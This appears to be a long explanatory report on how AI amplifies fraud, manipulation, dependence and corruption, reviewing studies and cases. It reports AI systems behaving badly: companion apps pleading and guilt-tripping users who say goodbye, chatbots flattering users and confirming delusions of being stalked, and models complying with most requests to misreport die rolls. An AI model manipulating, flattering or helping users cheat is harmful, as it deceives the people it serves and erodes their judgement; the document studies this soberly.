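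So far, AI seems to make scam gangs' captive workers more productive without replacing them. Insiders said that ChatGPT helped them write in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. A gang can therefore use a captive who speaks none of its victims' languages, which widens the range of people gangs have reason to traffic. Higher productivity could also make each captive more profitable and give gangs a reason to take more of them. If AI became cheaper than forced labour, gangs would need fewer captives, which would be a real benefit even if the scams continued.

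Gressel and colleagues think full automation is inevitable as models get cheaper and police put more pressure on the compounds. A fully automated operation would not need dormitories that police could raid. Their prediction is plausible for the contact and trust stages, but their interviews suggest that people will keep handling the money for some time.

Nobody knows whether gangs would release workers they no longer needed, abandon them in a foreign country or force them into other work. Gressel and colleagues recommend that governments treat forced workers as victims, protect them from prosecution and help them return to normal life. Automation would make that help more urgent if many people left the compounds at once. It could also make the gangs harder to investigate, because much of what outsiders know about them comes from workers who got out.

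### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as a friend, partner or confidant. Users have usually chosen these apps freely, and no criminal is trying to steal their savings. But most of the apps make more money when people use them for longer, so the companies have a reason to make leaving difficult.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps responded when someone tried to leave. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers checked the replies for manipulation.

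| App | Replies that used a manipulative tactic (%) |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59 |
| Talkie | 57 |
| Replika | 31 |
| Character.ai | 26.5 |
| Chai | 13.5 |
| Flourish | 0 |

The average was 37.4% for the five apps other than Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs as a well-being app. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and roughly a fifth implied that the chatbot would suffer. Others demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding on to them.

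To find out whether these replies worked, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to talk with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants who received an ordinary farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who received the plea "I exist solely for you, remember?" stayed for 42 seconds. The most effective reply, in which the chatbot said it wanted to say one more thing, kept people for 98 seconds.

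People stayed in the conversation because they were curious about what the chatbot would say, or because it had made them angry and they wanted to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why they stayed. About three quarters of those who sent at least one more message repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, as they might with a person who wouldn't let them go.

An extra minute and a half is a small harm, and the experiment can't show whether these tactics make anyone dependent, because participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually needs an established relationship, so someone who has confided in a chatbot every night for a year might feel much guiltier about leaving.

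Between 12% and 23% of real conversations with other chatbots included a goodbye, but the share rose above half among the longest conversations. The people most attached to a companion chatbot may therefore be the most often exposed to the tactics it uses when they say goodbye.

### Flattery

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

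Two experiments with 1,604 people tested how a flattering chatbot affects its users. In one, participants had a live conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. The flattering chatbot left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

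Users find it hard to guard against flattery from a chatbot. Someone who asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister may feel that the chatbot has understood her, and she can't easily tell that it would have agreed with her sister too.

### Harmful patterns in real conversations

The largest study of ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their own moral judgements or leading them to act against their values.

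A small model filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. A difference of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one, so the rates below are approximate.

| What the model looked for | Share of conversations (%) | About one in |
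|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076 | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048 | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018 | 5,600 |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable | About 0.3 | 300 |

The first row describes only a risk, since the user may not have believed anything the chatbot said. The second and third rows come closer to actual harm, but they probably miss many cases, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

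Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by flattering them, and it rarely invented facts. In some conversations it used words like "CONFIRMED" to support a user's belief that relatives or government agencies were stalking them. Other conversations involved people who thought they were prophets. The user typically asked for confirmation, received it and then made a larger claim. Some users later ended relationships or confronted the people they suspected.

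Other users let Claude make personal decisions for them. They asked what to say to a partner, sent Claude's words unchanged and came back for the next message. A few later wrote that they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

The risk depended on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of disempowerment, compared with under 1% for software development. Software development made up around 40% of use, which lowers the overall average. A companion app that people use mainly to talk about their lives could have much higher rates than Claude, though the study didn't test one.

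A small percentage of chatbot conversations can still be a large number. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day had the same rate as Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would carry a severe risk of false beliefs. The number of people involved could be smaller, because one person can have many conversations.

The study can't show how many of these people would have been better off without a chatbot. Someone who already believes the government is following them might find support for that belief on a website or from a friend. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone over time or compare them with similar people who didn't use AI. Anthropic was also studying its own product with its own models, but the researchers published their rating instructions so that others could repeat the work.

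It is also unclear whether the problem is growing. In more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could be because Claude changed, because different people were leaving ratings, or because users became more willing to discuss personal problems.

Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average conversation. They gave lower ratings when they had acted on advice and regretted it, but when they had adopted a false belief, they still rated the conversation above average, presumably because they didn't know the belief was false. A company that relied on these ratings would miss some of the most serious cases and could train its model to produce more of them.

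Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's training encouraged disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers and had Claude produce 32 responses to each. A second model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then selected the response it scored highest. The selected responses were about as likely to be disempowering as Claude's responses overall, so on these prompts the training signal neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers.

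### What users gain

People also benefit from companion chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that talking to an AI companion can reduce loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. In one of their datasets, 314 people talked with a companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. A week is too short to show whether the benefit lasts or whether people begin to neglect their friends.

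Feeling understood may explain both why chatbots can relieve loneliness and why they can be used to exploit people. The participant in the scam experiment also felt heard, by an AI that was following a plan based on real scams. The feeling doesn't show whether the chatbot, or whoever controls it, is acting in the user's interests.

Heavy use is not always harmful. In Anthropic's study, about a quarter of the conversations that showed at least moderate dependence involved someone whose other sources of support had collapsed. For such a person, a chatbot may be better than nothing. Taking it away can also hurt. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users described something like grief.

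Flourish offered emotional support and let every simulated user leave without pressure, which gives some reason to think that an app can provide company without manipulating people. The audit didn't measure whether Flourish's users felt less lonely than users of the other apps, so we don't know whether they benefited as much.

### Harm that nobody planned

In a romance scam, AI makes the deception easier, but a person chooses the victim and intends them to lose money. When Claude told a user that a conspiracy was real, there was no sign that anyone intended this.

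The manipulative goodbyes are harder to classify because De Freitas and colleagues observed what the apps wrote, but not why they wrote it. A company might have instructed its chatbot to make people feel guilty. The model might have imitated clingy characters from fiction, or users might have written such characters themselves, since several of the apps let people create their own.

A chatbot could also start using guilt as a result of testing. Suppose a company tries two versions and keeps the one that people use for longer. If that version happens to plead with users, the company has selected the tactic without anyone specifying it. After a dozen such tests, the chatbot might be very manipulative, although every employee could honestly say they had only tried to make it more engaging. The company would still be responsible for what it chose to measure.

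Better measurement could sometimes benefit both companies and users. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative goodbye messages made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. Needy and coercive messages had the strongest effects. A company that measured only conversation length would think these messages were working, but if it also tracked how many users came back, it might remove them. Tracking returning users is less likely to lead companies to remove flattery, because people tend to enjoy it and want more.

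Plaintiffs have asked American courts to decide how far a company is responsible for such harm. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that its safeguards were inadequate. Other families and users sued OpenAI later that year over suicides and delusions that they blamed on the chatbot.

OpenAI denied liability in its answer to the Raine suit in November 2025. It has said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people to real-world support. The suits rest largely on claims of defective design and failure to warn, which the families could prove without showing that anyone at the company wanted ChatGPT to cause harm.

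## Has it made corruption worse?

AI has made it easier to imitate public support, but nobody has measured whether it has increased corruption. The evidence consists of a few cases where it is still largely unclear who was responsible, and laboratory games in which people could lie for small sums. In one game, advice from an AI made people about as dishonest as advice from a person did. In another, people cheated much more when they could leave the cheating to a machine, although nobody was trying to persuade them.

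### What counts as corruption

The campaign group Transparency International defines corruption as the abuse of entrusted power for private gain. For example, a councillor in Ruth's town who is trusted to choose the best company for a bus contract would be abusing that power if she chose one because it paid for her holiday.

A company that sends a lobbyist to tell a councillor that its buses are cheaper is lobbying lawfully in most democracies, as long as the lobbyist follows the rules on gifts and disclosure. If the company instead sends the councillor 500 emails from residents who don't exist, it deceives her and may break the law. But if she believes the emails and votes accordingly, she hasn't abused her power. The emails are part of a corrupt deal only if she had already sold her vote and is using them as an excuse.

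AI could contribute to corruption by showing officials fake public support or by persuading people to act dishonestly. The owner of a popular chatbot could also use it to promote their own interests. An increase in corruption would be hard to detect, because people hide bribes and the number of convictions depends partly on how hard the police look. Transparency International's index ranks countries by how corrupt they seem to experts and business people, so it can't show whether AI played a part.

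### Letters to a regulator

In June 2025, Southern California's air pollution authority was considering a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* This plan attracted tens of thousands of opposing emails, and the board rejected it.

Using public records that the authority's staff confirmed, the Los Angeles Times later found that more than 20,000 of the comments had come through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, has taken credit for the campaign, but that doesn't show that he knew of any emails sent without consent.

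The authority's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the comments in their names. Even if those five had been a random sample, the true share of unauthorised comments could be from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick denies sending any email without consent or using AI to fabricate messages.

Canary Media described the authority's checks as inconclusive and reported that no formal investigation had begun. In February 2026, California Environmental Voters' *Advocates call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney* listed as unknown who had funded the campaign and whether anyone had broken the law. State lawmakers then asked the attorney general to investigate, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Both environmental groups supported the clean-air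 rules, so they had an interest in discrediting the opposition.

Similar allegations have been made elsewhere. The Sierra Club reports that the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed at least ten emails to the Bay Area's air authority had been sent in people's names without their consent. The group behind that campaign had used Speak4, a different AI-integrated platform. Officials in North Carolina said constituents had denied sending messages about gas infrastructure, and California Environmental Voters links those allegations to CiviClick.

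These cases don't show that the emails changed a decision. Board members in Southern California may have had other reasons to reject the plan, and there is no evidence that any of them gained personally. By the definition above, the known facts suggest possible deception of a public body rather than corruption.

Faking millions of public comments doesn't require a language model. In 2017, the American telecoms regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A college student used automated software and invented names to submit over seven million, and a campaign funded by broadband companies accounted for millions more.

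AI's main contribution is probably to make each message different. When thousands of people send the same letter, officials can recognise it as one campaign and give it less weight. A language model can write about the cost of a new boiler in one email and a landlord's difficulties in the next, so a single campaign looks like thousands of residents writing independently. It is unclear how much of the wording in the California emails came from AI.

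A comment written by AI can still be genuine. If Ruth asks a chatbot to turn her complaint about the bus tax into a clear letter to the council, then reads and signs it, the letter expresses her view. A letter that someone else wrote by hand and sent in her name without asking her would mislead the council. To find out how many people really object, officials have to check the senders, which software that detects AI writing can't do.

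### Fake accounts and chip exports

Lobbying campaigns can also fake public support on social media, where officials and their staff may see it. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described more than 400 accounts that appeared to be sockpuppets, false identities controlled by someone else. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that often criticises AI companies.

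Since November 2025, the accounts had posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit, mostly about American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. They generally took the side of Nvidia, which makes the chips, and defended Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time. They claimed to be ordinary people, including a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. X listed about 80% of them as based in the United States, but warned that nearly all of those locations might be wrong.

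Some posts targeted people with influence over the rules. Accounts in the network insulted members of Congress from both parties, and dozens of the accounts replied to Chris McGuire, a former national security official who argues for tighter controls. He received more than 100 replies from them in about a year, or roughly two a week, which a well-known commentator might barely notice.

Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has gone out of business. The same accounts had promoted other causes, including one side in Sudan's civil war, so the operator seems to have worked for several clients. It is not known who paid for the posts about chips. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of the accounts and had tried without success to find out who was behind them. The posts helped Nvidia's cause, but that isn't evidence that Nvidia ordered them, because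 chip buyers, investors or a foreign government could have wanted the same policy.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote the posts. Six accounts defended Huang in nearly the same words, and one posted the same reply three times in eight minutes. A capable language model could have avoided such repetition, so these posts look more like copying or crude automation. Either way, the network shows demand for fake public support on this issue, and AI could supply it more convincingly.

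Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, since few people would take policy advice from an unknown account. He is probably right about the individual arguments. The accounts might still have created a synthetic consensus, making the policy look less popular than it was. But nobody has asked lawmakers or their staff whether they saw the posts or what they thought of them.

### Advice to cheat

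Corruption often needs accomplices, and someone has to persuade them to take part. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested whether AI could do some of that persuading. They asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result, and paid them 50p for each point they reported. The researchers couldn't tell whether any individual had lied, but honest reports should average 3.5, so a clearly higher average shows that some people did.

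Most participants first read a short piece of advice encouraging them to be honest or dishonest. People wrote some of these pieces, and GPT-J, a 2021 language model that is tiny by current standards, wrote the rest after further training on human examples. The table shows the results for participants who weren't told whether a person or GPT-J had written their advice.

| Advice | Average report | Reported a six (%) |
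|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7 |
| Be honest, by AI | 4.00 | 21.9 |
| Be honest, by a person | 3.92 | 19.3 |
| Be dishonest, by AI | 4.59 | 32.4 |
| Be dishonest, by a person | 4.58 | 38.9 |

If everyone had been honest, about 16.7% would have reported a six. Some people therefore lied without encouragement, and more lied after reading dishonest advice. The difference between AI and human advice in the last column could be due to chance. Advice to be honest had no clear effect, whether it came from AI or a person.

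Telling participants that an AI had written the dishonest advice didn't protect them from its influence, and they reported an average roll of 4.61. The researchers think dishonest advice gives people an excuse to over-report. Participants who had read it rated over-reporting as more justifiable than those who had read honest advice did (41 versus 28 on a 100-point scale). However, they gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, so some may have been excusing a lie they had already told.

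The stakes were very low, since the extra 0.6 points were worth about 30p and only one participant in ten received the reward. Lying to researchers about a die roll also involves no entrusted power and no risk of prison. Leib and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who lied in this game were also more likely to dodge train fares or miss work without a reason, but taking a bribe is a much bigger step.

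The results may also understate what a current chatbot could do. GPT-J's advice was a single paragraph, while a modern system could answer someone's doubts one by one. But many modern chatbots have training that discourages them from urging people to lie. The experiment can't show which difference would matter more.

### Cheating without persuasion

AI can also increase dishonesty without changing anyone's mind. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a similar game with ten rolls that paid one cent per point. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a machine. The researchers varied how people instructed the machine.

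| Method of reporting | Honest participants (%) |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95 |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75 |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | About 50 |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15 |

People who wrote a rule for each number had to state the lie, for instance by telling the machine to report a six for every two. Those who turned the dial towards profit could leave the method to the machine. Köbis and colleagues argue that this vagueness makes cheating morally easier, because people can get the money without thinking of themselves as liars. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results.

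Instructing the AI in ordinary language didn't have the same effect. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI, there was no evidence that they asked the AI to cheat more than they asked the human to. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, a far smaller share than with the dial.

However, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. The human helpers were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, even though complying would have earned them more. Adding a line that explicitly banned misreporting reduced the models' cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may behave differently.

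This suggests that AI could help a corrupt official without persuading anyone. A mayor who wants a contract to go to his cousin normally needs a clerk to adjust the scores, and the clerk may refuse or tell a reporter. If software ranks the bids, the mayor could instruct it to favour "trusted local partners" and to generate the justification. He would have one fewer person to convince and one fewer potential witness. Nobody has tested this in a real public office. Software can also keep a record of its instructions, which investigators could later read.

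### What the owner of a chatbot could gain

The companies behind popular chatbots want things from governments, such as lighter regulation, public contracts and permission to build data centres. A company could instruct its chatbot to favour the company's position when users ask about these subjects. Outsiders already try to influence chatbots. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) describes an Israel-backed institute that published reports using technology designed to get ChatGPT to cite them. A chatbot's owner wouldn't need to publish anything, because it controls the chatbot's instructions.

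People in the AI industry spend money to influence public opinion. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that over 80 influencers on X were probably paid to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. One post disclosed that it was an advert and named Build American AI, a group that doesn't reveal its donors and has links to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These campaigns used human influencers and are not evidence that OpenAI has altered ChatGPT's answers.

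A company that slants its own chatbot isn't necessarily corrupt. Newspaper owners have long used their papers to support policies that suit them, and many people regard that as free speech, though readers usually know which side a paper is on. A much clearer case of corruption would be a minister dropping an investigation into the company in return for favourable chatbot answers about herself before an election. Investigators would have no payment to trace. Such a deal is hypothetical, but it shows how a company's control of a chatbot could benefit both sides.

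The owner would face practical limits. Covert remarks in unrelated conversations had little effect in the eight-week experiment, and users noticed Grok's statements about South Africa within hours. An employee could also leak the instruction, and journalists could ask several chatbots the same questions and compare the answers.

These limits are weaker if the aim is to influence officials rather than the public. Suppose a legislator's aide asks a chatbot to summarise a bill on AI safety. The aide has raised the subject and will probably read the whole answer. A summary that played down the bill's benefits could affect the advice the legislator receives. Slanting the answers for a few hundred people in such jobs might matter more than shifting millions of voters very slightly, and it would not show up in opinion polls. There is no evidence so far that a company has tried this.

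### Using AI against corruption

The same abilities could help people expose corruption. If the cost of the bus contract doubled after the council awarded it, Ruth could give a chatbot the old and new versions and ask what had changed. It might find the clause that allowed the increase, explain it in plain English and help her request the council's emails about it. Reporters used public records to trace the comments in California, and AI could make that kind of work possible for people who don't know the law or don't have time to read hundreds of pages.

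Some older tools already do part of this job. In 2016, volunteers in Brazil began building Rosie, a program that looks for suspicious expense claims by members of the lower house of Congress. It posted its findings on Twitter so that the public could ask the politicians to explain. Rosie analyses records and doesn't persuade anyone, so it is evidence that AI can help with scrutiny but little evidence about the effects of conversation. An unusual claim may have an innocent explanation, and so may anything a chatbot finds in Ruth's contract. She would need to check it before accusing anyone.

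Chatbots that only urge officials to be honest look less promising, because such advice had no effect in the die game. Helping citizens complain may work better, because an official who expects someone to read the contract has a practical reason to behave. But the agencies that handle complaints have limited staff. If AI also makes it easy to send thousands of false or trivial complaints, a genuine report of bribery could take longer to reach an investigator.

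## Does AI mainly enlarge existing harms, or does it create new ones?

AI has so far mainly enlarged existing harms. This is still a concern, because a harm can grow tenfold without changing in kind. Some cases do not fit this description well, especially chatbots that confirm a user's delusions, where nobody had a harmful aim for AI to amplify.

### An older idea about technology

The view that technology amplifies what is already there predates chatbots. In *Real-Time Politics*, Agre (2002) examined ten popular ideas about the internet and politics, such as that it would replace parliaments with referendums or shift power from large organisations to individuals. He criticised research on the subject for repeatedly assuming that a technology imposes its own logic on society. In his account, people use a new technology to pursue goals they already have, through the parties, companies and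 other institutions they already belong to. The internet "changes nothing on its own", but it can strengthen existing forces, which may then change something.

Amplifying existing forces can produce something new when it upsets the balance of forces behind an institution. One of Agre's examples is opinion research. As it gets cheaper, both sides in an election can target voters in the middle more precisely, so results get closer. The American presidential election of 2000 was so close that the error margins of old voting equipment caused a political crisis, though the parties wanted only what they had always wanted. *The Dynamics of Policy in a Networked World*, an essay that uses the same model, expects new effects to arise only indirectly, when amplification upsets such a balance.

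Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, argues for a stricter version of the idea, in which technology multiplies what people intend and are able to do but can't make up for a lack of either. He imagines a researcher and a poor farmer from a remote village, each with a computer, an internet connection and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more because of education, confidence and social ties. Toyama concludes that technology tends to widen inequality, because better-off people have more access to it, more skill in using it and often different aims.

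Before the 2024 American election, the campaign group Protect Democracy called AI a "threat amplifier" that was unlikely to create new kinds of threat, in *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse*. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and regard many of its social risks as existing instabilities that it amplifies. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects mainly that superintelligent AI could bring enormous changes, but this objection has little bearing on persuasion by today's chatbots.

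Toyama's version fits language models imperfectly. A computer in 2011 couldn't write the farmer's appeal, but a chatbot can write it in fluent English and suggest where to send it. In the phishing experiment described earlier, AI-written emails did as well as those by human experts, so an unskilled criminal had more to gain from AI than a skilled one, which is the opposite of what Toyama's theory predicts. But AI replaces only some of the missing capacity, since it still can't give the farmer rich friends or give a new gang somebody to launder its money.

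### Quantity, quality and personalisation

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, took on three fears about AI and misinformation and argued that all of them were overblown.

The first was that AI would flood the internet with falsehoods. They replied that demand, rather than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume, and that producing more wouldn't give anyone more time to read it. Falsehoods were already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user saw very few of them. A small number of very active users consumed most of it, and they tended to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions.

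This argument has held up well for published propaganda, since most of the covert operations that AI companies have exposed found few readers. But it depends on people choosing what they read. A scam gang messages its targets uninvited, and Ruth, the pensioner who counts the comments about the bus tax in her town's online group, only wants to know what her neighbours think.

AI has also changed how people search for information. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) describes someone who overhears a rumour about "15-minute cities", an approach to urban planning, and looks it up. The first thing this person sees will probably be a summary written by AI. If that summary supports a conspiracy theory, the theory reaches people who weren't looking for one.

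The second fear was that AI would make falsehoods more convincing. Simon, Altay and Mercier pointed out that forgers already had Photoshop, that most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets, and that AI can also improve reliable journalism. They cited an estimate that the appeal of misleading content would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for misleading content to outweigh reliable content. For example, if someone reads 50 reliable articles for every misleading one and AI made them read ten times as many misleading articles, they would still read five reliable articles for each misleading one.

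Newer evidence weakens this argument because the threat has changed. In 2023, better quality meant more professional-looking text or more realistic pictures. In the later experiments, AI outperformed people by making many claims quickly in conversation, which isn't possible in an article or a picture.

Researchers also disagree about how easily people are fooled. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false. But in the experiments with expert persuaders, people's suspicion that their partner was lying was almost unrelated to how inaccurate the partner's claims were. Both findings could be right, because judging one news item is much easier than checking a dozen claims while somebody waits for a reply.

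The third fear was that AI would tailor falsehoods to each person. Simon, Altay and Mercier replied that reaching people was the main cost, that tailored political adverts had small effects at best, and that language models had no direct information about their users. Their view that tailoring has little effect still looks right, since personal data added less than half a point in the largest experiment. Their point about user information is out of date, because chatbots can now keep notes on earlier conversations.

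In a footnote, they also set aside as "entirely speculative" the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with many people and then feed them misinformation. By late 2024, workers in scam compounds were already using ChatGPT to help win victims' trust.

Simon and Altay have since reviewed the elections of 2023 and 2024 and found that the predicted upheaval didn't happen. They think politicians' own willingness to lie mattered much more than AI. They also cite 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, in which the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. In another study, 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. Simon and Altay worry that alarm about AI distracts from older threats to democracy, such as stopping people from voting and intimidating election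 officials.

Those studies mostly tested one-way adverts and human campaigners, so they can't establish what a chatbot could do. But the eight-week experiment with covert arguments also supports the sceptics. Their case is strongest on elections and much weaker on fraud. Simon, Altay and Mercier themselves list scams among the problems that panic about misinformation could overshadow.

### The case that something is new

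One argument that AI creates new harms is that it lowers the cost of persuasion, making it profitable to defraud people who previously had too little money to be worth targeting. Suppose a gang spends $60 on each person it courts, mostly to house and feed its workers, and one in a hundred hands over money. Each victim costs the gang $6,000, so it loses money on anyone with less than that to take. If a model cuts the cost to $2 per person and the success rate stays the same, the gang breaks even at $200 per victim. A pensioner with $2,000 in savings then becomes a profitable target.

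The pensioner used to face almost no risk from this crime and now faces some, a change that is missed if we describe only the gang's unchanged motive. Defenders of the amplification view can fairly reply that the same gangs are committing the same crime for the same reason. They can also fairly point out that insiders still considered trafficked workers cheaper than a model, so the cost of a long scam may not have fallen very far yet.

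Another argument is that fake agreement does damage even when nobody believes it. If Ruth learns that one operator ran 25 of the 40 accounts in her town's group, she may stop trusting the other 15 too. Simon, Altay and Mercier answer a similar worry about the "liar's dividend", the chance to dismiss real evidence as fake because fakes are easy to make. They point out that politicians did this before modern AI, as when Donald Trump questioned whether the "Access Hollywood" recording of him was authentic. In their view, whether such a denial works depends mostly on partisanship and how much people already trust the speaker. They also warn that exaggerated alarm about AI could reduce trust in accurate news.

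None of the studies described here measured whether fake accounts made people less trusting, so this harm is plausible but unproven. But AI can now word every fake letter to a regulator differently, so officials have to doubt the real ones too.

The third argument concerns the handful of companies whose chatbots talk privately with more than a billion people. Each answer goes to one person, so rivals can't easily read it and criticise its slant, as they can with a newspaper. This difference counts against the amplification view, which treats the owners of chatbots as successors to newspaper owners.

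The best reply is that the limits described earlier, such as the weak effect of covert persuasion, make a large hidden shift in public opinion unlikely for now. Even so, no newspaper owner had this kind of access to private conversations. This access is better evidence of a new power than of a new harm, because nobody has shown that a company deliberately used it to sway its users.

### Four numbers multiplied together

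Part of the disagreement is about words. Agre himself asked what "new" even means, since few political events are completely without precedent. It may be more useful to ask how much harm AI adds, and where. A rough way to do this is to multiply four numbers:

harm = offenders × people reached per offender × success rate × loss per success

An invented fraud shows how the total can grow while each number stays within familiar bounds.

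| Term | Before AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 100 | 125 | 1.25 times |
| People reached per offender | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4 times |
| Success rate | 1% | 2% | 2 times |
| Loss per success | $1,000 | $1,000 | None |
| Total loss | $1 million | $10 million | 10 times |

AI only amplifies existing harm in this example, in the sense that nobody has a new motive or commits a new kind of crime, but there are ten times as many victims. If all four numbers rose by 80%, the total would again be about ten times as large, because 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 is roughly 10.5.

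Real figures are rarely this neat. In the FBI's 2025 data on investment fraud, the number of complaints, which depends on the first three terms, rose by 52%. The average loss fell, so total losses rose by only about 31%.

The evidence suggests that the term AI changes most isn't the same for all four kinds of harm.

| Harm | Term that AI seems to change most | What limits the total |
|---|---|---|
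| Political influence | Success rate, once a conversation has started | Few people reply to a campaign or raise its topic |
| Fraud | People reached per offender | Gangs still want human specialists to ask for the money |
| Dependence | People reached, because users come by themselves | Severe signs are rare in each conversation |
| Corruption | Possibly the number of offenders | Evidence comes mainly from games with tiny stakes |

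Because these factors are multiplied together, one very small factor keeps the total small, so chatbots can beat champion debaters and still win a campaign only a few hundred supporters per million texts. This suggests watching reach, which would grow a great deal without any improvement in the models if voters began asking chatbots about candidates as routinely as they ask about recipes.

The corruption entry is based on the die-rolling experiment, in which about 17 times as many people were dishonest when they could turn a machine's dial towards profit as when they reported the rolls themselves. Toyama could say that the temptation was already there, since he accepts that guns magnify "latent hurtful intent". But if every new offence counts as proof of a latent motive, no evidence could count against the amplification view.

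### What the multiplication leaves out

Some harms have no offender. When Claude told users that their relatives really were stalking them, nobody had set out to deceive those users. With no offender, the formula multiplies by zero and gives zero harm. Toyama's theory has the same problem, because it describes technology as multiplying capacity "in the direction of human intent". Agre's version handles these cases better because it can treat the wish to please customers as an existing commercial force, and because he expected some effects of amplification to surprise everyone involved. Flatterers have always existed, but few people had one who was available at any hour and would discuss the same subject indefinitely.

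The formula leaves out other losses, such as those to people and organisations that offenders never contacted. For example, a charity may lose donations because its genuine appeals now look like scams. The formula also omits harm to the trafficked workers who send the messages.

The formula also treats each success as separate, but some harms depend on how the successes combine. If a thousand human advisers misread a bill, they will probably make different mistakes, some of which will cancel out. If their employers all use the same model instead, they may all get the same mistake. The formula also fits elections poorly, because a shift too small to matter in most contests can decide a very close one.

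### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

If Toyama is right that technology only multiplies the intent of whoever uses it, a chatbot should be about as good at spreading truth as at spreading falsehood. The best test so far comes from experiments in which researchers instructed chatbots to argue both for and against conspiracy theories.

The research began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which talking to a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%.

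To find out why it worked, the same researchers then ran an experiment with 1,290 Americans, changing one feature of the conversation at a time (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*). Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
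| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the ban on facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Smaller differences could have gone unnoticed, because each comparison could reliably detect only gaps of at least about six or seven points. The short replies still came to 588 words per conversation, well above the roughly 320 a debater would write in six replies, so they don't contradict the finding that AI beats human experts through speed and length.

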